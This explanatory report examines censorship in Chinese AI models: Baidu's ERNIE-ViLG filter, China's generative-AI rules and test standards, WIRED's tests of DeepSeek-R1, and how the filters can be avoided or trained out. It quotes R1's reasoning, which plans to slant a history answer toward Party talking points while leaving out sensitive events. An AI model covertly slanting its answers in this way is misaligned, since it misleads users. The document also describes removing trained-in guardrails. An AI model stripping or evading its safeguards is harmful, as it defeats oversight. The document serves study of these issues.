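# Zeyi Yang's reporting on censorship built into Chinese AI models

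## What has Zeyi Yang reported, and which Chinese rules lie behind it?

Zeyi Yang covers Chinese technology for WIRED. He previously reported on China for MIT Technology Review, and his work has also appeared in outlets including Protocol, Rest of World and Nikkei Asia, according to the Shorty Awards' biography *Zeyi Yang*. Since 2022 he has written about what Chinese AI systems refuse to show or discuss. He first covered an image generator from Baidu, then the tests that a Chinese standards committee drafted for AI companies, and in January 2025 the language model DeepSeek-R1, which WIRED tested in three settings.

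Some technical terms recur in this reporting. A model's weights are the very large set of numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it responds wherever someone runs it. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, which produces a base model. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, including what it declines to say. A distilled model is another model, usually a smaller one, that developers train on the first model's outputs. R1 and models like it write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer. A model is open-weight if a company publishes its weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them (WIRED's articles use "open source" for this).

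Censorship can happen at the application level or the model level. At the application level, the company's website, app or API (the interface through which other programs call a model) blocks a question or an answer, and the model plays no part in the blocking. At the model level, training has made the model itself refuse to answer or slant its answers. Anyone who downloads the weights and runs the model independently avoids the company's application-level censorship, but the model-level censorship remains.

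### Baidu's image generator

In late August 2022, the Chinese search company Baidu released a demo of ERNIE-ViLG, a model that understands Chinese and turns written prompts into pictures. Users soon noticed that some prompts produced no picture. Yang described the pattern that September in the MIT Technology Review article *There's no Tiananmen Square in the new Chinese image-making AI* (2022).

In the magazine's own test, the demo blocked the names of Xi Jinping and Mao Zedong, the word "revolution", and "climb walls", a Chinese metaphor for using a VPN. It also blocked the name of Robin Li, Baidu's founder and chief executive. That block looks more like a company's choice than a government's. Tiananmen Square was also missing, and Yang thought this was probably because of its association with the massacre there, which China censors heavily.

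Ordinary words like "democracy" and "government" went through alone, but "democracy Middle East" and "British government" did not. Yang doesn't explain why, though he notes that Chinese social media companies usually keep their own lists of sensitive words, based on government instructions and operational decisions. Baidu had published no moderation policy for the model and declined to comment. A list that included certain combinations but not the single words would produce this pattern, as would software that scored the whole prompt. The test can't distinguish between the two.

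On Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, users whose prompts were blocked at first saw the message "Sensitive words found. Please enter again", which Yang calls a surprisingly honest admission. By 12 September, prompts were still being blocked, but the message had changed. Users now read that their input "doesn't meet relevant rules" and that they should adjust it, with no mention of particular words as the reason.

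Both messages concern what the user typed, so this was most likely application-level censorship, in which a filter blocks the prompt before the model draws anything. Outside testers could not check whether ERNIE-ViLG could have drawn Tiananmen Square without the filter.

Western image generators also had limits. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 barred sexual content, the faces of public figures and images of medical treatment. Yang asks where moderation ends and political censorship begins, and mostly lets two people he interviewed answer. Badiucao, a Chinese-Australian political cartoonist who was among the first to spot the blocks, wants no limits of either kind on his own art, but he thinks it is different when a government steps in because an image "harms the country or the national government". Giada Pistilli, principal ethicist at Hugging Face, finds the line harder to draw because it varies with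 culture and law. She wants Baidu to publish its reasons and state whether the law required a block or the company thought the content was wrong. Outsiders could then tell which blocks the state had ordered and which Baidu had chosen, though this would not settle where the line belongs.

Yang ends by suggesting that Chinese AI models, like Chinese social media platforms before them, might thrive under rigorous censorship because "they're too useful to give up". In one Chinese video creator's comparison, ERNIE-ViLG drew Chinese historical figures, celebrities and food more accurately than DALL-E 2 or its rival Stable Diffusion. Yang was writing before OpenAI released ChatGPT and had little to go on besides the history of social media.

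### The Interim Measures of 2023

China had no finished rules for generative AI at that point. Yang could cite only a January 2022 proposal to ban AI-generated content that "endangers national security and social stability". The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft specifically for generative AI in April 2023. It issued the final text with six other central bodies on 10 July, according to the Library of Congress's *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023). The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, keeps China Law Translate's English version.

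The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including through an API. They don't cover research and development that never reaches that public. Providers are legally responsible as producers of online content and must act promptly when they discover illegal content. The listed remedies include stopping its generation, removing it, and correcting the model through further training, which changes the model's weights and not just a website's filter.

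WIRED's January 2025 article on DeepSeek condenses the content rule into one quotation: the law forbids AI models to generate content that "damages the unity of the country and social harmony". In AGORA's copy, Article 4 has "undermining national unity and social stability". "Stability" is the closer rendering of the Chinese (社会稳定), though little hangs on the word. The short quotation leaves out more than it mistranslates. Article 4 starts with a duty to uphold the Core Socialist Values, the Communist Party's official list of values. It then names kinds of content that other laws already prohibit, among them:

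- calls to subvert the state or overthrow socialism
- threats to the country's security or interests, and anything that damages its image
- incitement to separatism
- the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity
- "fake and harmful information"

"Harm to the nation's image" alone could cover most of the criticism of China that a user might request from a chatbot. The measures define none of these phrases. A company reading the measures in the summer of 2023 could not know how much its model had to suppress or how an official would check.

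### From vague duties to pass marks

On 11 October 2023 the standards committee TC260, which consults companies, academics and regulators, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). Yang reported on it a week later in MIT Technology Review, in *China has a new plan for judging the safety of generative AI* (2023). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who had pointed the draft out to him, said it gave companies "a rubric or a playbook" for complying with rules full of vague requirements. Sheehan also called it an adaptation to an already very sophisticated censorship infrastructure.

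According to Yang's article, the rule for training data works by sampling. A company randomly selects 4,000 pieces of data from one source and blacklists the source if more than 5% of them (more than 200) are "illegal and negative information". A sample of that size is fairly precise. If the true share is 5%, 95 out of 100 samples will give a result within about 0.7 percentage points of it.

TC260's draft has two separate checks, which Yang's summary combines into one. The first limits bad material to 5% of each source and doesn't specify a sample size. In the second, people manually examine 4,000 items from the whole training collection. At least 96% must be free of the risks listed in the draft, so at most 160 can be bad. The mistake matters a little because the second check is stricter. A company could use only sources with 4.5% bad material, pass the first check on every source, and still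 fail the second.

The draft also barred companies from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. TC260 kept that clause when it issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* as a technical document in February 2024. The training-data chapter of the final standard omits the clause, but companies must still filter all training data for illegal and unhealthy material.

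That final standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is the version in force in 2026. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued *Cybersecurity Technology – Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. Its main numbers are nearly the same as those in the draft that Yang read.

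| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample, no size given | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| All training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type (text, images and so on) | At least 96% clean |
| All training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |
| The model's output | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
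| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

Companies also need a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which they must update at least weekly. The list must include at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks under "socialist core values" and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums total 2,500, and the company chooses the rest, at least 7,500 keywords. The private word lists that Yang described in 2022 are therefore now part of an official requirement.

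A model that refuses more questions does better on one refusal test but risks failing the other. The standard includes questions about China's system, image, history and "heroic martyrs" among those a model should answer, so a model that refused every question about China would fail. It has to give acceptable answers about the political system, which favours training it on an official line over having it refuse. However, the Central European Institute of Asian Studies observes in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) that companies most likely write the harmless questions themselves. A model could then meet the 5% limit and still refuse many innocent questions close to a sensitive subject.

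Under a definition in the 2025 standard, the 90% mark applies to what the model itself puts out, before any other processing, so a provider can't reach it with a filter of the kind ERNIE-ViLG appeared to have. The provider has to change how the model answers, and the standard suggests fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) as one way. Another clause has providers use keywords and classification software to screen what users type, so the standard calls for censorship both inside the model and around it. Whatever a company trains into the weights stays there when it publishes the model, unless it publishes a different version from the one it tested.

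It is less clear how strictly officials apply these rules. "GB/T" means a recommended national standard, and most of the figures are in an appendix "for reference", although the 90% mark and the 5% limit on sources are in the main text. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published the English translation, doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so fast.

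The standard also doesn't help with the question Yang raised about ERNIE-ViLG. It lists subversion among 31 risks, alongside pornography, gender discrimination and copyright infringement, and a company tests for them all in the same way. CSET's note on the 2024 draft of *Cybersecurity Technology* similarly groups hate speech and bullying with criticism of the Party's monopoly on power, as content the Party finds objectionable.

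### Filing before launch

A filing requirement gives the tests their force. Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover any public chatbot, must undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the provider files its algorithm with the central CAC and, separately, its generative AI service with the provincial office. Under TC260's 2024 document, the provider submits its safety assessment with the filing. If it did the assessment in-house, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legality sign the report.

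A company that only builds on someone else's filed model, for example through an API, has the lighter duty of registering its application with the local office. A live application must display its model's name and the filing or registration number.

The list grew from 64 services in December 2023 to 302 a year later, as Cui (2025) reports in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. By the end of 2025 it had 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China published its latest count on 20 November 2026 in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice on newly filed services. By 31 October, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing and 955 applications or functions had registered locally. September and October accounted for 133 of the services and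 224 of the applications or functions.

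## Where did WIRED find the censorship in DeepSeek-R1?

WIRED found censorship both in DeepSeek's own service and in the trained model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1 as an open-weight model on 20 January 2025. Yang's article, *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works—and How to Get Around It* (2025), appeared in WIRED eleven days later. WIRED questioned R1 in DeepSeek's app, on the servers of Together AI (a US company that hosts open-weight models), and on its own computer using Ollama, a program for running models locally.

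Each setting puts different software around the weights. In the app, DeepSeek can check both the question and the answer with its own filters. Together AI runs the weights without those filters, though any host can add others. WIRED's computer ran only the model and Ollama. So a block that occurs only in the app is application-level, and a slant that persists outside the app is model-level. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, uses R1 as a case study because open weights let outsiders separate the two kinds. With a closed model, they can't tell whether censorship comes from training or from filters.

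The comparison works only if the weights are the same in every setting, and a result from one host may not hold for another. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that three DeepSeek models, including R1, refused the same five questions in an unpolitical task. The questions were about the state-owned company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. According to the study, a model that refuses nothing through an intermediary might still be filtered at its maker's own endpoint.

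### The answer that vanished

WIRED asked R1 in DeepSeek's app how the authorities had treated Chinese journalists who report on sensitive topics. R1 began a long answer that mentioned journalists being censored and detained. Shortly before it finished, the whole answer disappeared and was replaced by a suggestion to talk about math, coding and logic instead. R1 had already written the text, so something outside the model must have removed it. Yang attributes this to the real-time monitoring that Chinese companies use to comply with the 2023 Interim Measures.

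Fortune had reported the same behavior a few days earlier. In *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, Meyer (2025) describes answers about the Tiananmen massacre and the Uyghurs that appeared on the screen before a stock apology replaced them.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, worked out how this happens. In March 2025 they put 80 questions to five Chinese chatbots in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, which makes 240 queries, and ran each query five times. They also decrypted the traffic between the browser and the company's server, so they could see more than a user sees. They found blocking at three stages:

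- **Input:** the service rejects the question before any search or answer begins.
- **Search:** the service looks for web pages and then stops, in most cases after the results have come back.
- **Output:** a filter reads the answer while the model is writing it and cuts it off.

DeepSeek's server sends an answer in small pieces, which the browser displays as they arrive. A normal answer ends with the code "stop". If the output filter blocks the answer, the code is "content_filter", and the page replaces the text with an error message. DeepSeek's blocked answers were on average nearly as long as its complete ones, which fits what WIRED saw. The filter can also block answers to harmless questions. "Who is the leader of China?" passed DeepSeek's input filter, but the output filter removed the answer, which contained Xi's name.

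Ablove and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, with web search on, and did not test R1. The filter sits outside the model, so R1's answers probably went through it too, but that is an inference.

Of the 240 queries, which the researchers had chosen to provoke blocking, DeepSeek blocked 88 at least once, compared with 186 for Baidu's chatbot and 14 for ByteDance's Doubao. DeepSeek and three of the other services blocked the same questions at the input stage in all five runs. Output blocks were much less consistent. Of 349 cases in which a service cut off its answer to a query at least once, only 29 recurred in every run, presumably because a model words its answer differently each time.

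DeepSeek's chat window gave no warning when it blocked an input, so a user could easily mistake the block for a refusal by the model. That confusion doesn't arise in WIRED's example, because the answer was visible before it disappeared.

### What remained outside the app

WIRED asked about the Great Firewall, the system China uses to block foreign websites, in all three settings. The copy on Together AI did not refuse to answer, but its short reply repeated the official position that China needs to control the internet. WIRED found that this copy often gave brief answers limited to government talking points, even though DeepSeek's filters could not have altered them.

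In the most striking example, WIRED asked the copy of R1 on Together AI for the most important historical events of the 20th century, a question that did not mention China. In its chain of thought, R1 wrote that the user might want a balanced list, but that it had to ensure the answer "underscores the leadership of the CPC [Communist Party of China] and China's contributions". It added that it should avoid sensitive events such as the Cultural Revolution unless they were necessary. A chain of thought may not accurately show what determined the answer, but a filter that deletes text could not have written this plan. R1 learned to do this in training, unless Together AI had added such an instruction, which is hard to imagine.

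TechCrunch repeated the example in *No, DeepSeek isn't uncensored if you run it locally* (2025) and attributed the chain of thought to a locally run copy, but WIRED attributed it to a copy on Together AI. Either setting is outside DeepSeek's control, so the conclusion about the weights stands, but "local" can mean a different and much smaller model. In its own quick check, TechCrunch also used the word "local" for a copy available through Groq, a cloud host. That copy answered a question about the 1970 Kent State shootings but refused one about Tiananmen Square in 1989.

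### Kevin Xu's test

Earlier in January, the investor Kevin Xu had published a similar comparison in his newsletter, Interconnected, and reached a different conclusion. He tried DeepSeek-V2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on his laptop, through the companies' own services, and on Nebius, an outside host with data centers in Finland and France. He asked whether anything politically significant had happened in China in 1989, and whether Xi Jinping was a good president.

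| Setting | DeepSeek, 1989 | DeepSeek, Xi | Qwen, 1989 | Qwen, Xi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Company's own service | Refused | Refused | Answered | Error message |
| Nebius | Refused | Answered in Chinese, in the style of state media | Answered | Answered |

Xu concluded that the censorship happens in the cloud layer and that the models themselves can answer. The laptop results support him, but DeepSeek's results on Nebius don't. DeepSeek does not run Nebius, and Nebius evidently wasn't filtering the 1989 question, because Qwen answered it there. DeepSeek's refusal to answer that question most likely comes from its weights, which is where WIRED found censorship in R1.

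DeepSeek probably answered on the laptop because Xu was running a different model from the one on DeepSeek's site. Xu says a Llama model he ran for comparison, at more than 40 gigabytes, was far bigger than either Chinese model. The full DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and would take up well over 100 gigabytes even when heavily compressed, so the laptop almost certainly ran the small "Lite" version. DeepSeek's site may have been using V3, which the company had released in December. Xu calls his test unsystematic and says he did it in under an hour on an aging Mac.

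Chance could also produce results like these. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a question once and answer it fully the next time. When Ablove and colleagues ran each question five times, the questions that a model itself refused at least once were refused in three runs on average, so someone who asked once would miss the refusal about 40% of the time. They also asked Qwen in Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had lost his post. In one run, it called his removal a normal personnel change. In the other four, it gave the official report and the widely reported story of an affair.

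WIRED's test has the same weakness, since the article describes a handful of prompts and gives no counts. WIRED found a clear case of each kind of censorship, which is enough to show that each exists, but measuring how often R1 censors would take many more prompts.

### How much R1 censors by itself

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied the model separately from DeepSeek's app. They took sensitive subjects from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, kept by the news site China Digital Times, and sorted them into 96 categories. They gathered questions on these subjects from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. To exclude prompts that any model might refuse on safety grounds, they dropped those that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe or harmful. They gave R1 the rest and kept only the prompts it censored, about 10,030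 in English.

Of those, 97.3% got a stock answer favorable to China. When asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, for instance, R1 replied that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times and that reunification will come. The other 2.7% got a plain refusal. The chain of thought was empty in both groups.

The collection includes only prompts that R1 censored, so the 97.3% is the share of those prompts that got a stock answer. It doesn't measure how often R1 gives stock answers to questions about Chinese politics in general.

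A separate test gives a better estimate of how often R1 censors sensitive subjects. Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories, then asked R1 all 2,880. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% of questions in 86. The lowest figure was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward. The categories were subjects that Chinese censors were known to care about, so the test doesn't show how often R1 censors ordinary questions about China.

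They also translated the 10,030 prompts. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Some drop from English was inevitable, because the prompts had been selected for getting a censored answer in English and R1 would not always censor the same prompt twice. This selection effect can hardly explain the whole gap between Chinese and Farsi.

*R1dacted* counts an answer as censored only if R1 skips its reasoning and gives a stock reply or a refusal. WIRED's best example would have counted as uncensored, because R1 reasoned at length about the question on the 20th century and planned a slanted list. The study therefore probably understates how often R1 slants its answers.

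*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) adds a comparison between countries that *R1dacted* lacks. DeepSeek explicitly refused 90.3% of English prompts about China and 11.1% of equivalent prompts about foreign countries, so its refusals depended much more on the country in the question than on the type of question. A testing center at NIST, the US government's standards institute, described R1-0528, an updated R1, as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. In another NIST evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American reference models did.

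### A much lower figure from DeepSeek's API

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) got very different numbers in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. In February and March 2025, they asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from the same archive through DeepSeek's API, where the company's filters and the model act together. Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced an error or an empty reply. For another 72 (11.1%), the chain of thought contained words from the topic but the final answer contained none of them.

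Much of the gap comes from what each study counts. A stock answer about Taiwan contains the word "Taiwan", so Qiu and colleagues would not flag it, while *R1dacted* would. The wording of the request probably matters too, because R1 wrote a chain of thought for nearly all 646 topics but for none of the *R1dacted* prompts.

The 11.1% is also a rough measure, because the check can count a topic as suppressed even when the answer discusses it in other words. None of the 20 control topics, which were unrelated to China, showed the pattern. But if 11% of all topics showed it for reasons unrelated to censorship, there would still be about a one in ten chance of finding none in a set of 20.

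### The copy on the laptop

It is also uncertain which model WIRED tested locally. Ollama's *deepseek-r1:671b-fp16* page lists seven models under the name "deepseek-r1": the full R1, with 671 billion parameters, and six distilled models with between 1.5 and 70 billion. The distilled models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further on material produced with R1. At one byte per parameter, the full model needs about 670 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, so WIRED's machine more likely ran one of the smaller models.

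Naseh and colleagues tested all six distilled models on their 10,030 prompts. Each model censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the prompts, or roughly 15 to 30, mostly about the Tiananmen massacre. DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored about 13%. Qiu and colleagues mistakenly cite the distilled models' rate as higher than the rate they found themselves, and suggest that the smaller models may have stricter moderation.

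Meyer ran an eight-billion-parameter version of R1 on a MacBook, and it answered questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs that DeepSeek's app had deleted. Those answers reveal little about R1 itself, because the laptop version is a modified Llama and runs without DeepSeek's filters. It still would not answer whether Xi had done anything bad, though it answered the same question about Donald Trump.

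Distillation can pass on censorship if the training examples contain it. Naseh and colleagues added censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 ordinary examples and trained a small Qwen model on the mixture. Ten such answers were enough to make the model censor its responses to 82% of new questions about Taiwan, and 30 raised that to 95.5%. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed. DeepSeek trained its own distilled models on about 800,000 examples. Those models rarely censor, which suggests that very few of the examples were political.

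## Can the censorship be avoided or removed, and does it limit adoption?

Anyone can avoid DeepSeek's filter by running R1 elsewhere, but changing what the model learned in training takes far more work, as Yang explained in a January 2025 WIRED article. Yang predicted that Chinese open-weight models would probably become more popular if outsiders could easily remove the censorship, and would be less useful and less competitive abroad if they couldn't.

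Yang described two ways around the filter. A user with an ordinary laptop could run one of the small distilled models, which also avoids the trained bias but is a different model from R1. A user who wanted the full R1 could rent servers outside China from a company like Amazon or Microsoft, which costs more, takes more skill, and leaves the trained bias in place.

Two other options address the bias itself. A developer can start from a base model, or can take R1 and train it further.

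| Option | DeepSeek's filter | Bias in the weights | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model on a laptop | Gone | Mostly absent | Weaker than R1 |
| Full R1 on an outside server | Gone | Still there | Cost and technical skill |
| Base model with new post-training | Gone | Whatever pre-training left | The developer must do the post-training |
| R1 with further training | Gone | Reduced where the new training reaches it | Leftover slant is hard to find |

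### What Yang's sources were doing

Eric Hartford, a developer known for uncensored versions of open-weight models, advised starting from a base model, which has had little training in refusing requests. DeepSeek had published the base version of V3, from which it built R1. But a base model mainly continues the text it is given. Anyone using one would have to train it to follow instructions and repeat the reasoning training that made R1 valuable. This approach also depends on pre-training having left little bias in the model.

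Perplexity, an American AI search company, had already put R1 into its paid search product. Its chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, told WIRED that the company had identified and countered R1's biases before adding the model. Some bias still affected the search results, so Perplexity was modifying R1. Shevelenko would not say how, in case DeepSeek tried to counteract the changes. DeepSeek could do that only in a later model, because it can't alter weights that other people have downloaded.

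Within weeks of R1's release, Perplexity introduced a version from which it said it had removed political censorship and pro-Beijing bias, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. Perplexity called this version R1 1776 and published the weights. Refusals are easy to count, but showing that no slant remains would require comparing answers on many subjects, including some that never mention China, like WIRED's question about the 20th century.

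Hugging Face's Open R1 project aimed instead to rebuild in public the data and full training code that DeepSeek had left out when it published R1's weights. The project later released collections of R1's reasoning on mathematics and programming problems, and small models trained on such material. These helped other developers reproduce R1's skills but did not address its political answers.

Leonard Lin, a co-founder of the Japanese startup Shisa.AI, told Yang that Qwen and DeepSeek were among the best models for Japanese-language tasks. He didn't want to give them up over censorship, so he experimented with ways to stop Alibaba's Qwen-2 from refusing political questions about China.

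### Models built from Chinese models

Another way to drop the censorship is to train a new model on a Chinese model's outputs. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026, Semafor) describes how CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash. When CTGT asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed. The new model answered that, according to the evidence, the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

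CTGT had expected some of the censorship to carry over through "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from training examples that seem unrelated to it. It tested this with 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. AI models from four American companies judged the answers. The censorship did not carry over. CTGT did not establish why, and it tested only one pairing of an original and a distilled model.

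This result agrees with Naseh and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek's own distilled models censored almost nothing. In their Taiwan experiment, censorship passed on only when the training examples included some censored answers, which may explain the result. CTGT built its model for financial work such as pricing options, so its training material probably contained few or no political answers. A company that distilled a Chinese model on news summaries or history questions might inherit much more of the censorship.

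The word "undone" in Semafor's headline is therefore too strong. DeepSeek V4 Flash censors as much as before, and CTGT has a second model that doesn't. The second model is also somewhat less capable. CTGT's distilled models did well on financial reasoning tests, but scored far below Moonshot's Kimi models and below Inkling, the largest American open-weight model.

Albergotti warns that if developers can remove censorship this easily, they can remove other guardrails too. That is plausible, since a model trained only on financial examples might not learn to refuse requests for help with hacking either. CTGT did not test such requests.

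### Do businesses care?

Kevin Xu told Yang that many companies outside China would put business needs ahead of moral objections. He argued that a company that wants help with code, mathematics or summaries of its sales calls doesn't need a model to discuss topics that are sensitive in China.

This is partly a claim about how often ordinary work runs into the censorship, and *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* provides a measurement. The study asked twenty models, eight of them from Chinese companies, 2,967 routine questions about companies' annual reports, such as what a company's revenue was or how fast it had grown. The Chinese models refused 18 times in 23,736 attempts, or 0.08%, in the final data. None of the other models refused.

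Fifteen of the 18 were refusals by the DeepSeek models over the Xi Jinping speech in Kweichow Moutai's report. The other three came from GLM 5, a model by Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Two concerned the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose filing mentions business disruption from protests in Hong Kong. The third concerned the Thai company PTT and had no obvious trigger.

The count of 18 refusals is on the low side. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 more questions when the study used Moonshot's own API, including six about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. The model answered all 20 when the same requests went through an intermediary, and the study kept those answers. Counting the 20 refusals would double the overall rate to 0.16% and raise Kimi's to about 0.7%. The study reached three of the other Chinese models only through intermediaries, so their counts of zero may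 also be too low.

Refusals this rare would be a nuisance for most companies. An analyst who covers Chinese state-owned companies would encounter them more often, but could probably avoid them by running the weights on another host, since the refusals came from filters. Slanted answers are a separate problem, and asking for a figure printed in a report is unlikely to reveal them. Albergotti's harder example, which worries financial firms, is how such a model would describe the risks in China's property sector.

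Yaqiu Wang, a fellow at the University of Chicago's Forum for Free Inquiry and Expression, told ChinaFile that political censorship shapes what a model learns, so false information can spread to unrelated subjects and make the model less reliable in general. The financial study doesn't support this, at least for reading documents. Kimi K2.6 ranked third of the twenty models in accuracy, at 83.5%, slightly above the human baseline of 82.8%, and almost never made things up.

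Xu also claims that companies will use the models anyway. ChinaFile gives two figures that seem to conflict. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, said 80% of the startups approaching the firm were using a Chinese open-weight model. Ramp, a financial services company with more than 50,000 American business customers, estimated that 0.1% of US businesses subscribed to DeepSeek.

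Casado was describing startups looking for investment, which are not typical businesses. Ramp counted subscriptions, which companies don't need if they download DeepSeek's weights or use them through an American host. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, said some businesses had tried DeepSeek and then switched to cheap, capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but he did not mention censorship.

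Use of Chinese models has grown quickly since then. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many models, Chinese models handled 11.5% of US companies' tokens (the small units of text that models process) at the start of 2026 and 45% by 7 July, according to the newsletter China AI Dispatch. The newsletter attributes the change mainly to price, and cites overseas companies that cut their costs by 30% to 95% by switching. OpenRouter's customers shop around for models, so the share among all US companies is probably lower.

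China's industry ministry said the same month that Chinese open-weight models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, according to *中国、AIオープンソースLLMの世界累計ダウンロード数が100億回を突破* (2026) in the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online (人民網日本語版). One developer can download a model many times, so that total doesn't measure the number of users. Still, the growth fits Yang's guess in the ERNIE-ViLG article that censored Chinese models might thrive.

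Xu was less accurate about regulated industries. Cyril Gorlla, CTGT's chief executive, told Albergotti that banks and similar firms are "stuck in paralysis" over models based on Chinese releases, partly because they fear inherited censorship. Gorlla has a stake in their decisions because CTGT sells models to companies, but he also knows these customers.

A company may also face criticism at home for using a Chinese model, even if the censorship doesn't affect its work. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, drew complaints in March 2026 for building its Composer 2 model on Kimi 2.5. Two committees of the US House of Representatives later asked Cursor and Airbnb to account for their exposure to Chinese AI. Governments that banned DeepSeek's app have mostly cited the security of user data, a separate concern from censorship.

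Leonard Lin thought Xu's argument didn't hold for every audience. He accepts that every model is biased and thinks Western models are just as censored, on other subjects. But he told Yang that a pro-China slant becomes a real problem when a developer adapts a model for Japanese users. One example would be a question about the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. The same concern applies to public projects. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) notes that Singapore's national AI program built a recent model on Qwen.

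### Will Beijing keep allowing open weights?

A Chinese company might be punished at home for publishing a model if foreigners can remove its censorship. Matt Sheehan told Yang that China's rules would allow officials to punish anyone who released a model's weights, but he thought Beijing had made a clear strategic decision not to, and that DeepSeek's success would reinforce that decision.

Beijing has had good reasons to stay with that decision. Cheung and Wang point to China's shortage of computing power. When a company publishes weights, developers elsewhere can improve the model, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to it. Chinese banks, government offices and the military can also run the model offline on confidential data. Companies also need to publish their models to enter the American market, according to a product director at Zhipu, who said that Americans "just don't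 accept your API" if the company is Chinese. This qualifies the adoption figures, because it implies that distrust does hold back the companies' own services and that they publish weights partly to get around it.

By the summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Two of Reuters' sources said the scope was still under discussion and the limits might cover only future models.

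Reuters also pointed to a roundtable in May where legal experts proposed three tiers. Developers of basic open-source tools would make a simple filing, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or inside China.

The Financial Times reported a plan that would matter more for censorship. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, officials were considering whether to let foreign users access the most advanced models online but not download their weights. Foreign customers could not then retrain those models or run them elsewhere, so they would depend on the companies' own services and whatever filters those apply.

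The draft published on 16 October was much milder. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, with public comments open until 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, gives the thresholds for large models, as described by an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV:

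- more than 10^26 operations in training
- more than 2 trillion parameters, about three times as many as R1
- capability among the top ten in the world

The draft would also ban exports of any large model trained on what China classes as "core data".

The commerce ministry explained how this would affect open releases in a Q&A, 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Companies that open-source restricted AI technology would get an automatic license almost as soon as they applied. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt from the controls, and this exemption should cover weights already published, such as R1's. Foreign use through an API, app or website would not count as an export of the model.

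Companies had to register exports of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement, before any rules were final. According to the CCTV-linked account that Stan quotes, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week and obtained rights to open-source their technology and license it overseas. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also became available for download that month.

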